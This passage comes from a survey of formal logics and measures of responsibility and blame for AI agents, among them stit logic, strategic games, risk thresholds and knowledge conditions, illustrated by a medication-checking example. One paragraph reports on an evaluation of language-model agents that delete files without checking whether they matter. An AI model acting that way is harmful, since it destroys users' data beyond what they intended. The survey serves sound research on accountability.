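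According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), causal responsibility in this sense corresponds exactly to the but-for test once a causal model is turned into a game. It therefore has the same weakness as that test in the case of Suzy and Billy, neither of whom could have saved the bottle alone.

### Groups that could have prevented it together

Parker and colleagues give a plainer example of the same weakness. Three men push a car off a cliff, though moving it takes only two. No single man's pushing guaranteed the fall, so nobody is actively responsible. No man could have prevented the fall by stopping, so nobody is passively responsible either.

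One remedy is to apply the definitions to coalitions. For a coalition C, [C]φ is true if φ holds in every history that its members' joint choices leave open. Any two of the men are then actively responsible, because their pushing together guarantees the fall and they could have prevented it by both standing back.

In the dose example, when all three agents choose at once, A1 and B together are actively responsible. A1's order and B's inaction guarantee the harm whatever A2 does, and B could have guaranteed safety by blocking the dose. The same is true of A2 and B. A1 and A2 as a pair are only passively responsible. The patient would have been safe if neither had ordered the dose, but their orders did not guarantee the harm because B could have blocked the dose.

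If B could have prevented the harm, then so could B together with A1 or any other agent in the hospital, because the additional members need only act as they did before. Every larger coalition that includes B is therefore passively responsible too, so passive responsibility is informative only for the smallest coalitions that could have prevented the harm.

Parker and colleagues also use coalitions to define individual responsibility, adapting a definition from Braham and van Hees. An agent has contributive responsibility if it belongs to some coalition whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the actions of the coalition's other members would not have guaranteed it on their own. Each of the three men qualifies as part of a pair. In the dose example, A1, A2 and B all qualify, as they did under the NESS test and for nearly the same reason. Under this definition, every outcome that was not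 inevitable has at least one responsible agent. The definition is broad, though, and does not reflect that B could have stopped the harm alone while A1 could not.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar's account also uses coalitions, but it assigns degrees of responsibility. Suzy and Billy each receive 1/2, because together they could have kept the bottle from breaking and neither could have done so alone. A test of prevention doesn't consider whose rock broke the bottle, so Billy receives the same share as Suzy even though his rock never touched it. In the finer causal model, his degree was 0.

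### Strategies and the plant-care robot

Preventing an outcome often takes more than one choice. For example, a checker might query an order, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to block the order. A strategy covers all these steps because it specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet.

*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) defines responsibility for strategies. Its model has one agent and an environment, which stands for everything the agent does not control. The two take turns choosing, starting with the agent, until the agent stops, which produces a finite sequence of choices called a trace. Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) describes such sequences using operators for "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". A specification in LTLf limits how the environment may behave.

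An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if its strategy produces the outcome in every permitted environment, and some other strategy would not have produced it in some permitted environment. For example, a robot that looks after a plant can water it at different times of day. If the specification permits environments with and without rain, a robot that waters in the morning is actively responsible for the plant's getting water. If the specification permits only environments with rain, the robot is not actively responsible, because the plant would get water whatever the robot did.

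The stit formula gives a different result in the first case. The robot had no option that guaranteed a dry plant, since it might have rained, so ◇[α]¬φ is false and the robot is not responsible in either form. This matters more when the outcome is bad. Suppose an arsonist burns down a house during a thunderstorm in which lightning might have burned it down anyway. The arsonist guaranteed the fire but could not have guaranteed that there would be no fire, and so is neither actively nor passively responsible for it. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that the condition leads to "leniency on blameworthy agents", but defends it because it keeps the relation between the two forms simple. De Giacomo and colleagues' definition is better here, although under it active responsibility no longer implies passive responsibility. If lightning would in fact have struck the house, the arsonist is actively responsible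 for the fire but not passively responsible, because he could not have prevented it.

Their passive responsibility uses the lower standard, with the environment's strategy held fixed. An agent anticipates passive responsibility if its current strategy would make it passively responsible in at least one permitted environment. For active responsibility, attribution and anticipation are the same, because the definition of active responsibility already covers every permitted environment.

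### When the agent has an excuse

The goalkeeper who dived the wrong way has an obvious excuse. De Giacomo and colleagues separate passive responsibility with an excuse from passive responsibility without one. They call the basic version weak. The strong version also requires that the alternative that would have avoided the outcome dominate the strategy the agent used. One strategy dominates another for a given goal if it achieves the goal in every permitted environment where the other does. An earlier version of the work, *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), calls the strong form "inexcusable", which describes it better.

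Suppose the plant should get water exactly once. The robot waters it in the morning, and then it rains in the evening. Given that weather, the robot could have met the goal by doing nothing, so it is weakly responsible for the failure. It is not strongly responsible, because doing nothing does not dominate watering once. On a dry day, doing nothing would have left the plant without water. A robot that waters the plant both morning and evening is strongly responsible, because it fails in all weathers, while a robot that does nothing succeeds when it rains exactly once.

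Weak and strong passive responsibility are linked to two kinds of strategy from reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of strategies that meet a specification. A dominant strategy succeeds wherever any alternative does. A strategy is best-effort if no alternative succeeds everywhere it does and also somewhere it fails. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent anticipates weak passive responsibility for an outcome exactly when its strategy is not dominant for avoiding that outcome, and strong passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort for avoiding it.

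Because dominant strategies seldom exist, an agent often cannot avoid the risk of weak responsibility. It can always avoid strong responsibility, though, by using a best-effort strategy, since one always exists. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that an agent should use a best-effort strategy, which will also be dominant whenever a dominant strategy exists. They provide algorithms for all of these tests. For the goalkeeper, diving left and diving right are both best-effort strategies, while walking off the pitch is not.

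The checker's position is easier than the goalkeeper's. Blocking every wrong order guarantees that no such order harms the patient, so a checker that lets everything through is strongly responsible when harm follows. But blocking every order, right or wrong, guarantees the same thing, so a checker that leaves the whole ward without medication is faultless if judged on this outcome alone. The remedy is to judge the checker on several outcomes, but Parker and colleagues leave comparing plans across several outcomes to future work.

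Anticipation can also help agents that cannot talk to each other. Parker and colleagues prove that if a shared goal is reachable and every agent picks a plan under which it anticipates no passive responsibility for missing that goal, the group reaches it. In the dose example, A1 and A2 would refrain from ordering the wrong dose and B would block it. Such plans do not always exist. Two drivers who must pick the same side of the road have none, because whichever side one picks, the other may pick the opposite side.

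### What a log leaves out

Holding the environment's strategy fixed is straightforward only if that strategy is known. A log records what the environment did, but not what it would have done had the agent acted differently. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore attribute passive responsibility to the agent on the basis of a log if at least one permitted environment strategy is consistent with the log and is one under which the agent could have avoided the outcome.

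In this analysis, A1 is the agent, and A2 and B are its environment. The log shows two orders and no block, which fits at least two versions of the checker B. One version never blocks anything. The other allows two matching orders because it treats each as confirming the other, but it blocks any order that arrives alone. With the second version, A1 could have prevented the harm by not ordering, because B would then have blocked A2's order. An investigator who has only the log must therefore find A1 weakly responsible, unless the specification rules out the second version. If the investigator can also read B's code and sees that it never blocks anything, they must clear A1.

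Strong responsibility is harder to establish from the same log, because refraining would have to do at least as well as ordering against every checker the specification permits. This condition fails if the specification permits a checker that blocks delivery whenever A1 orders but not when A2 orders alone. Against that checker, A1's wrong order would have saved the patient, so refraining would do worse. Someone has to decide which possibilities are too strange to count, much as a causal modeller has to exclude the odd settings in which Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses.

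All these definitions assume that a strategy either avoids the outcome or does not. Mu, Najib and others have extended active and passive responsibility to settings where a choice only changes the probability of the outcome.

### Joining cause to prevention

Causal tests identify agents that contributed to an outcome, while strategic tests identify agents that could have prevented it. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, define both tests in one framework and then require an agent to meet both. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how actions change the world. In their version, every agent makes one move simultaneously at each time step, and the combined moves determine what changes.

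The causal part adapts the story of Suzy and Billy. Suzy's stones are small, and she needs two throws to break the bottle. Billy's stone is large, and he needs one. The scenario has four steps:

- Step 0: Suzy picks up her stones.
- Step 1: Suzy throws her first stone, and Billy picks up his.
- Step 2: Neither does anything relevant.
- Step 3: Both throw, and the bottle breaks.

To find the causes, Karimian and colleagues begin with the step at which the outcome became true and stayed true, here step 3. They replace some of that step's moves with "wait", a move that has no effect, and look for the smallest sets of remaining moves that still break the bottle. Suzy's throw is one such set and Billy's is another. Karimian and colleagues then work backwards from each set to the earlier moves that made it possible or effective. Billy could not have thrown without first picking up his stone, and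 Suzy's second throw would not have broken the bottle without her first.

This produces two complete causal chains. In one, Suzy picks up her stones and throws twice; in the other, Billy picks up his stone and throws it. If Suzy's second stone had broken the bottle before Billy threw, his throw would have belonged to no chain, so the method handles late preemption. Each step of a chain includes only the moves the chain needs, so the two throws in step 3 never appear together in one chain.

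A coalition is causally responsible for an outcome if every member made a move other than waiting in the same complete chain. It has passive strategic responsibility if the outcome occurred and the coalition could have avoided it with a different joint strategy, given everyone else's strategies. It has combined responsibility if it meets both tests.

The main example is a poisoning. Two killers each add half a lethal dose to a drink, and a waiter serves it. The second killer plans to serve the drink if the waiter does not. A guard could intervene but does nothing. The outcome is an attempted murder, which occurs once somebody serves a fully poisoned drink and the guard has not intervened.

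| Coalition | Causal | Strategic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
| The guard | no | yes | no |

Only causal contribution and the ability to prevent the attempt together separate the killers from everyone else; neither test does so alone. The killers' poisoning is in the causal chain, and they could have refrained. The waiter also contributed by serving the drink, but could not have prevented the attempt because the second killer would have served the drink anyway. The guard could have prevented the attempt but did nothing that contributed to it.

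The waiter is not responsible under the definition, which is the right result for the wrong reason. She seems innocent because she did not know about the poison, and the model does not represent knowledge. If she had seen what the killers were doing and served the drink with pleasure, the second killer would still have been standing by, so she would still have no strategic or combined responsibility under the definition. In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases with a similar kind of backup to attack the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided. The condition ◇[α]¬φ rests on the same principle, so his objection also applies to the stit definitions.

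The killers' conviction also depends on how much poison each one adds. If each adds half a lethal dose, either killer could have prevented the attempt alone, so each meets both tests without the other. If each adds a full lethal dose, there are two chains, one for each killer's poison, and both include the waiter's serving. Neither killer could then have prevented the attempt alone. They could have prevented it together, but they no longer appear in the same chain, so as a pair they are not causally responsible. By adding more poison, the killers have escaped combined responsibility both singly and jointly. The only coalition that still meets both tests is the second killer and the waiter, who share a chain and could between them have left the drink unserved. The rule that keeps superfluous moves out of a chain is reasonable as part of a definition of cause, but requiring a whole coalition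 to fit inside one chain produces this result.

### Is letting an order through an act?

In the dose example, either order is enough to cause the harm, as in the case with two full lethal doses. Suppose first that delivery goes ahead unless B blocks it, and that B lets everything through. Replacing B's move with "wait" changes nothing, so B appears in no chain. One chain contains only A1's order and the other only A2's. A1 and A2 are each causally responsible, but neither could have prevented the harm alone. Together they could have prevented it, but they do not share a chain. B could have prevented it but is not a cause, so no agent or coalition has combined responsibility.

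In a variant of this case, the pharmacy delivers nothing until B sends an approval. A1 and A2 order the wrong dose as before, B approves it, and the patient suffers the same harm. Replacing B's move with "wait" would now stop the delivery, so B's approval is in both chains. B could also have withheld approval, so B has combined responsibility.

| Agent or pair | Delivery unless B blocks | Delivery only if B approves |
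|---|---|---|
| A1 alone, or A2 alone | causal only | causal only |
| A1 and A2 together | strategic only | strategic only |
| B alone | strategic only | causal, strategic and combined |

B has the same two options in both designs, with the same results. The stit formulas and the Halpern–Pearl conditions give B the same verdict in both. Karimian and colleagues' combined test does not, because they hold that doing nothing is never an actual cause. The combined test's verdict therefore depends on which moves the modeller counts as doing nothing.

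The two designs differ in what happens when the checker crashes, and this difference counts against the verdict. The approval design then delivers nothing, so the patient is safe from wrong doses, while the blocking design lets every wrong order through. A hospital would usually prefer the approval design. Yet a working checker that passes a wrong order has combined responsibility only under that design, so a vendor that cared about this score would have a reason to offer the blocking design, even though it is more dangerous.

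Karimian and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not divide responsibility among the members of a coalition and leaves out what the agents knew and intended. They also mention the bystander effect, in which many people could have stepped in and none did. They suggest adding obligations, so that when a child gets muddy at a daycare centre, the worker there is more strongly responsible than the other bystanders. Obligations would also suit the case of B, whose degree of responsibility likewise depended on its job once the causal model ranked situations by normality.

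## Is an agent responsible for making harm more likely?

In the dose example, B is passively responsible under the stit formula because blocking the order would have guaranteed the patient's safety. But suppose a block fails once in every million deliveries. B then has no option that guarantees safety, so it is no longer responsible for letting the wrong dose through, even though the case has barely changed. Holding the other agents' actions fixed does not change this, because it is still uncertain whether the block would have worked. Definitions that depend on a guarantee are still in use. For example, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) interprets "could have done otherwise" as having a strategy that guarantees prevention whatever the other agents do.

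*Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show that, under such definitions, an agent can choose a much riskier option than necessary and not be responsible for the harm that follows. A program that advises on health care has to choose a treatment for a patient who has a 60% chance of dying if untreated. The chance is 55% with treatment A, 30% with B and 10% with C. If the program chooses A and the patient dies, it is not responsible, because the patient might have died under C as well.

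### Blameworthiness as a rise in probability

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how far an agent's choice raised the chance of an outcome. They start from the agent's epistemic state, which consists of the causal models and contexts the agent considers possible, a probability for each, and a utility for each way things could turn out. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ, the rise in probability is

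δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr([Act ← a] φ) − Pr([Act ← a′] φ))

where Act is the variable for what the agent does. The rise is 0 if the alternative would have been at least as likely to lead to φ.

This number alone would be too harsh. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. Bob's inaction raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but people do not usually blame someone for refusing to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore reduce the rise when the alternative costs more than the action the agent took:

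db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c(a) is the expected cost of a, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

Suppose that B, before it decides, cannot tell the wrong order from many similar ones, most of them harmless. Letting such an order through carries a 0.02 chance of harm, and blocking it carries none. Blocking costs 5 units more, because it delays the patient's treatment and takes up a pharmacist's time. With N = 10, B's degree of blameworthiness for letting the order through is

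0.02 × (10 − 5) / 10 = 0.01

The modeller chooses N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the size of the discount is "somewhat subjective". With N = 6, B's score falls to about 0.003, and with N = 100 it rises to 0.019. B's vendor would presumably argue for a small N and the patient's lawyer for a large one, and the definition does not settle who is right. The lawyer could also raise N by adding a costly action to the model, because N must exceed the cost of every available action. If the model lets B shut down the whole pharmacy at a cost of 1,000, N has to be above 1,000 and B's score cannot fall below 0.0199, even though nobody thinks B should have shut down the pharmacy. The modeller also decides which consequences count as costs, and whether to use the agent's own probabilities or those it ought to have had.

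Blameworthiness is scored for a particular outcome, so a better alternative matters only if it would have made that outcome less likely. Suppose six people are certain to die if nobody pulls a lever, and pulling it would cut one person's chance of death to 0.2 but wouldn't help the other five. Someone who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever requires no sacrifice, 0.8 for the sixth.

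This probabilistic measure shares a weakness with the but-for test. If A1 is certain that A2 will order the same dose, A1's order does not raise the chance of harm, so A1's blameworthiness is 0. The same holds for A2 if it is equally certain about A1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar result "disconcerting" in the case of fishermen who each expect all the others to overfish. They suggest scoring the group as a single agent, but leave open how to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members.

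Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are more comfortable with the same result in one of Frankfurt's cases. Jones poisons Smith, while Black stands ready to persuade Jones to shoot Smith if Jones does not poison him. If Black is certain to succeed, Jones has a blameworthiness of 0 for Smith's death, even though he intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that such certainty is unrealistic, and that any doubt about Black makes Jones's score positive. This reply is weaker for software, because if A1 and A2 are copies of one program reading the same notes, each can be almost certain of what the other will do, and both scores will be close to 0.

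### Too much risk, avoidable risk and added risk

Gladyshev and colleagues keep the structure of the strategic definitions but apply it to the probability of harm. They began with a fixed limit on acceptable risk in *Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's example, Alice has been drinking at a party and can either take a taxi or drive home. The chance of an accident is 0.01 in the taxi and 0.05 if she drives, and the limit is 0.02. She is responsible for exceeding the limit if she drives, even if she gets home safely, but not if she takes the taxi and it crashes.

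The 2026 paper expresses this definition and two new ones in a single logic. For one agent i, they come to the following:

Exceeding a threshold α: Pr(φ) > α ∧ Y ∃a Kᵢ[i:a] Pr(φ) ≤ α

Not minimising risk: ∃r (Pr(φ) ≥ r ∧ Y ∃a Kᵢ[i:a] Pr(φ) < r)

Increasing risk: ∃r (Pr(φ) > r ∧ Y (Pr(φ) = r ∧ ∃a Kᵢ[i:a] Pr(φ) ≤ r))

Y means "one step earlier", Kᵢ means "i knows that", and [i:a] means "after i does a, whatever the others do". After each step, the model records how likely that step was to result in φ. A patient who survives treatment A is therefore in a state where the recorded probability of death is still 0.55.

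To be responsible, the agent must have known which action would have kept the risk down. The existence of such an action is not enough, just as a person can't open a locked safe without knowing the code. For a group to be responsible, every member must have known that the joint action would have worked, and no smaller group can have had such an action.

The number r comes from a finite list of probabilities that the modeller fixes in advance. Most probability logics can compare the chances of two events in one state, but not the chances of one event in two different states. With a finite list, "for some r" can be written as a long "or" with one case for each probability, which makes the comparison between states possible. Gladyshev and colleagues note that people often state risks using fixed levels. Medicine leaflets, for example, describe side effects that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

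In the treatment case, the adviser is responsible for not minimising the risk if it chooses A or B, because C was safer. It is never responsible for increasing the risk, because the chance of death is 60% without treatment and all three treatments lower it. It is hard to accept that an adviser that chose A did not increase the risk, because the chance of death is 55% under A and would have been 10% under C.

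Under the threshold definition, whether the adviser is responsible depends on the risk limit α. If the limit is 20%, the adviser is responsible for choosing A or B, and if it is 40%, only for choosing A. If the limit is 5%, the adviser is not responsible whatever it chooses, because no treatment brings the risk that low. A regulator who tightened the limit from 20% to 5% would therefore excuse the worst choice. That choice is excused for the same reason if responsibility requires that the adviser could have prevented the harm with certainty.

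The other case concerns a self-driving car on a motorway. Its risk of an accident is 0.001% if it keeps its speed, 0.005% if it speeds up, and zero if it stops in a car park. The risk before it chooses is also 0.001%. Testing whether the agent could have prevented the harm with certainty is too severe here. Under that test, a car that has an accident while keeping a normal speed is responsible because it could have parked. The table uses a threshold of 20% for the treatments and 0.001% for the car.

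| Choice | Certain prevention | Exceeding threshold | Not minimising | Increasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Treatment B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Treatment C | no | no | no | no |
| Keep speed | only if an accident happens | no | yes | no |
| Speed up | only if an accident happens | yes | yes | yes |
| Stop | no | no | no | no |

The threshold column looks best only because someone picked a suitable limit for each case. Gladyshev and colleagues observe that endangerment laws do not usually set a numerical limit. They present the logic as their main contribution and expect different settings to need different definitions.

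A definition that requires minimising risk works for the adviser, but one that only forbids adding risk works better for the car. The relevant difference seems to be cost. In the example, the adviser can choose C over A at no cost, whereas a car that parks to avoid all risk does not reach its destination. The three definitions leave cost out, but the blameworthiness formula includes it, so it can handle both cases. If the treatments cost the same, the adviser's score is 0.45 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C. The car's score for keeping its speed is at most 0.00001, before any discount for the cost of stopping. Gladyshev and colleagues also describe a variant of the minimising definition that tolerates a small excess of risk, ε. With ε set at 0.002%, the car may keep its speed but not speed up. This gives the right result but does not explain why the smaller excess is acceptable.

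The definition based on increasing risk also needs a starting level of risk, and it is not always obvious what that should be. In the treatment case it is the risk if nobody treats the patient. By the same reasoning, if the pharmacy delivers unless B blocks the order, the risk is already 0.02 before B decides, and B does not increase it by letting the order through. If the pharmacy delivers only after B approves, the risk starts at 0 and B's approval raises it to 0.02. B is therefore responsible under the approval design but not under the blocking design, which is also the result of Karimian and colleagues' combined test. The minimising definition makes B responsible under both designs, but it would also make B responsible for passing any order with even the slightest risk.

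### Dividing a probability among several agents

When neither car braked at the snowy junction, Mu and Najib assigned them responsibility shares of 0.64 and 0.24. These add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because a crash would still have had a probability of 0.12 if both had braked, and no one is held responsible for that 0.12.

Mu and Najib calculate the shares by giving every coalition a value. This value is the probability of the outcome when the coalition's members keep to the strategies they actually used and everyone else switches to whatever makes the outcome least likely. An agent's share is its Shapley value, the average amount by which it raises this probability when it joins a coalition. Agents with identical effects receive equal shares, and an agent that never raises the probability receives nothing.

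This method deals better than the stit formula with a checker whose block can fail. Under the stit formula, B has no responsibility if its block has any chance of failing, whereas under this method B's share declines gradually as blocking becomes less effective. In the dose example, if a block fails 10% of the time, B's share falls from 2/3 to 0.6, and A1's and A2's rise from 1/6 to 0.2 each. At a 50% failure rate, all three agents have 1/3. If a block never works, B's share is zero and A1 and A2 have 1/2 each.

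Mu and Najib build these shares into probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic (PATL), a logic for what coalitions can achieve when outcomes are uncertain. The PATL formula

⟨C⟩ P≥0.9 [ψ]

means that coalition C has a strategy that gives ψ a probability of at least 0.9 whatever the others do. Their extension adds operators for expected reward and for an agent's degree of responsibility. A designer can use it to state, for example, that the second car's responsibility for a crash in the next step is at most 0.3 under a given combination of strategies. This is true if neither car brakes, because the second car's share is 0.24.

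*Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier paper by Mu, Najib and Oren, presents a logic with operators for causal responsibility. According to Gladyshev and colleagues, its definition of passive responsibility follows Parker and colleagues' lower standard, which holds the other agents' actions fixed. Gladyshev and colleagues keep the stricter standard in their own definitions.

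### Agents that count responsibility as a cost

For agents that trade responsibility against reward, Mu and Najib define the utility

expected reward − λ × degree of responsibility

where λ sets how much responsibility matters compared with reward. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The strategies may be random, so a car might brake with a probability of 0.7.

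Suppose that each car at the snowy junction gains 1 unit of reward by not braking, that λ is 10, and that the reward does not include damage from a crash. If the first car does not brake, its share of responsibility is 0.48 when the second car brakes and 0.64 when the second car does not. Multiplied by λ, these shares give penalties of 4.8 and 6.4 units, both more than the 1 unit it gains, so the first car brakes. The second car's share for not braking is then 0.08. Its penalty is 0.8 units, less than the 1 unit it gains, so it does not brake.

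The equilibrium therefore has a 0.2 chance of a crash, compared with 0.12 if both cars brake. The second car drives on because its brakes are so poor that using them would make little difference. It brakes only if λ is above 12.5. Choosing λ is therefore a decision about safety, much as choosing N is a decision about how far cost excuses an agent. Mu and Najib also solve a numerical example of their own, but its formulas do not match their definition. The formulas give both cars a responsibility of 0 if neither brakes, while the definition gives 0.64 and 0.24, so the resulting equilibrium is unreliable.

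### Risks that never turn into harm

Under all three of Gladyshev and colleagues' definitions, an agent can be responsible for a risk even if no harm follows. One argument for this is that the agent does not control whether the risk leads to harm. A car that speeds up creates the same 0.005% risk whether or not it crashes, yet under the older definitions it is responsible only if it crashes. Criminal law already punishes some people for creating danger. Gladyshev and colleagues cite offences such as drink-driving, leaving very young children alone at home and leaving firearms where a child can reach them. They also want their definitions to cover near misses, such as autonomous cars that drive fast and close together without colliding.

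Some evaluations of AI agents take a similar approach. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) includes instructions for grading a language-model agent that deletes files without checking whether they matter. The grader must judge how likely the files were to be important. The grader also considers whether the user might prevent a harm, for instance by remembering an event that the agent failed to set a reminder for.

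Compensation is different, because there must be a loss to compensate. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists harm and loss among the requirements for negligence in the UK, along with a duty of care and a breach of it. In *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025), even the model of responsibility based on risk and negligence requires the agent to have caused damage or injury.

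Ordinary moral judgement seems to use both standards. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which people judged how wrong an act was largely by what the agent believed and intended, but also considered what the act caused when judging punishment. Their own framework separates blameworthiness, which depends only on the situation before the action, from actual causation, which depends on what happened afterwards.

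It also makes sense to separate responsibility for risk from responsibility for harm in the dose example. If B lets through fifty orders that each carry a 0.02 chance of harm, one patient will be harmed on average, and B's blameworthiness is 0.01 for each order. An engineer deciding whether to change B's rule should give the harmless cases as much weight as any harmful ones, because B took the same risk in all of them, but only a patient who was harmed has a claim to compensation.

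Responsibility for risk alone is harder to prove, though. A hospital can establish from its records that a patient received the wrong dose, but the 0.02 is an estimate that depends on which orders count as similar. The estimated risk may be tiny if B's vendor groups the order with many routine prescriptions, but large if the patient's lawyer groups it only with orders for unusually high doses. B's blameworthiness rises in proportion to that estimate.

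## What did the agent know?

In the dose example, the order was wrong, and once B let it through, the patient was certain to be harmed. The 0.02 in B's blameworthiness instead reflects how the case looked to B, which could not tell this order from many harmless ones. People usually accept such ignorance as an excuse. Beckers gives the example of a hotel guest who causes a short circuit by turning on the light and could not have known this would happen. A definition of responsibility therefore needs to represent what the agent knew.

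### Situations and probabilities

Logicians usually represent knowledge as a set of possible situations. Suppose that B sees the drug and the dose but not the patient's weight. B cannot tell a case in which the dose is too high from one in which it is right. The formula K φ, "the agent knows that φ", is true if φ holds in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. B does not know that the order is wrong, because the order is right in some of the situations that look the same to B.

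The alternative is to give each situation a probability. For Chockler and Halpern, a situation is a causal model together with a context, so an agent can be uncertain about the facts or about how the world works. A doctor may not know whether the patient has high blood pressure, or may not know what a drug does to people who have it. Chockler and Halpern use these probabilities to define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility:

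degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × dr(s)

The sum runs over the situations s that the agent considered possible before acting, and dr(s) is the degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1) or 0, that its act would have in s.

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds a live bullet, the other nine hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because each had one chance in ten of firing the live bullet. A marksman who was wrongly certain of holding a blank could have a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0.

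When sets of situations represent what the marksmen know, nobody is to blame. In *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao blame an agent for an outcome only if it knew beforehand of an action that would have prevented the outcome. No marksman knew of one, since the live bullet might have been in someone else's rifle. Each can tell from the recoil what they fired, but only knowledge from before the shot counts. Naumov and Tao also define "seeing to" a death, which requires knowing, when pulling the trigger, that the shot will make death certain. Every marksman in a squad without blanks sees to the death, but none does if even one blank is issued at random.

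Loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks does not change the marksmen's degree of blame. Naumov and Tao quote a 1947 army procedure in which an officer loads eight rifles, one to three of them with blanks, and places them in a rack at random. If k rifles are live, a live shot has a degree of responsibility of 1/k, and each marksman has a k/8 chance of firing one. Every marksman's degree of blame is therefore 1/8, however many rifles hold blanks, even if none do. This seems the better result, because otherwise a company could clear all its software agents of blame by choosing at random which agent's decision took effect.

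### Knowing which action would work

An agent may have an action that would prevent harm without knowing which action it is. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, describe a robber standing in front of a safe. The banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch. Typing 23087 would open the safe, and the robber knows that some code would. But the robber does not know which one, and a wrong code shuts the vault door with the robber inside. Two formulas of stit logic separate these kinds of knowledge:

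- K ◇[R] open: the robber knows that one of the available options opens the safe. This is true.
- ◇ K [R] open: the robber has an option that the robber would know opens the safe. This is false, because any code the robber might type fails in some situation that the robber cannot rule out.

Broersen uses the lower formula to express the ability to do something knowingly. According to *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022), the logicians Horty and Pacuit prefer a separate operator for types of action, such as "typing 23087", and the question is still open.

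Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, apply the distinction to a road accident. A truck whose brakes have failed is approaching a junction where it should give way to a car. The car's driver sees that the truck is not slowing, but cannot judge its speed. She knows that one of two actions, slowing down or speeding up, will avoid a collision, but not which one. She slows down, and they collide. Speeding up would have prevented the collision, so she is passively responsible under the basic stit formula. Naumov and Tao excuse her, because they blame an agent only if a single action would have prevented the outcome in every starting situation the agent could not tell from the actual one. They would blame a self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio and slowed down anyway.

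Their definition also ensures that an agent that is to blame for an outcome knew beforehand that it would be to blame if the outcome occurred. But the definition gives the car's manufacturer a reason to leave out the radio.

Knowledge is harder to define for a group. Naumov and Tao say a coalition knows whatever follows from its members' combined information. If one robber knows the first two digits of the code and another knows the last three, the pair knows how to open the safe. Jamroga and Ågotnes point out that this makes sense for a gang that can talk beforehand. Robbers who cannot communicate must each be able to identify the same plan, know that the others can too, know that the others know this, and so on. Combined knowledge is therefore a harsh standard for software agents that cannot communicate.

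### A checker that cannot tell

Ramírez Abarca has a formula for knowingly letting something happen, called informational-passive responsibility. For B and the harm D it is

D ∧ K ¬[B]¬D ∧ ◇ K [B]¬D

In words, the harm occurred, B knew that it was not guaranteeing the patient's safety, and B could have chosen an option that it would then have known guaranteed the patient's safety.

Suppose B decides after the orders have arrived and cannot tell a wrong order from a right one. B knows that blocking would prevent the harm in either case, so the last part of the formula is true. The middle part is false because B cannot rule out that the order is right, in which case letting it through keeps the patient safe. B therefore does not know that it is failing to guarantee safety, so B is not responsible under the formula.

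Under Naumov and Tao's definition, B is to blame in the same case, because it knew that blocking would prevent the harm and did not block. They deliberately do not require the agent to know that the outcome will occur, because a murderer is to blame even without learning that the victim died. But a checker can prevent harm from any order by blocking it, so under this definition even the most careful checker is to blame whenever an order it passed does harm. The definition works better if the outcome is "the patient gets the wrong treatment", which includes going without a needed drug. Like the robber, B then has one right option and no way of knowing which it is, so it is not to blame.

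But B might have been able to find out. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) extends the idea to several steps. An agent is responsible if, at some point, it knew how to reach a position from which it would know how to avoid the outcome. If B could have asked for the patient's weight before deciding, it knew how to avoid the wrong treatment and is responsible for it.

The excuse in Ramírez Abarca's formula depends on right orders being perfectly safe. If even the right dose harms one patient in a million, letting an order through never guarantees safety, and B loses its excuse because it knows this. The formula can also be too lenient. If right orders are perfectly safe, a checker that considers an order 98% likely to be wrong gets the same excuse as one that considers it 2% likely, because neither can rule out that the order is right. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen had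 already added probabilities to a stit logic in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), where they discuss responsibility and excuses.

### What it ought to have known

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes calculate blameworthiness using the probabilities that the agent should have had, rather than the agent's own. For example, a driver who has had several beers may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may sincerely believe that a drug is harmless because they never read its warnings.

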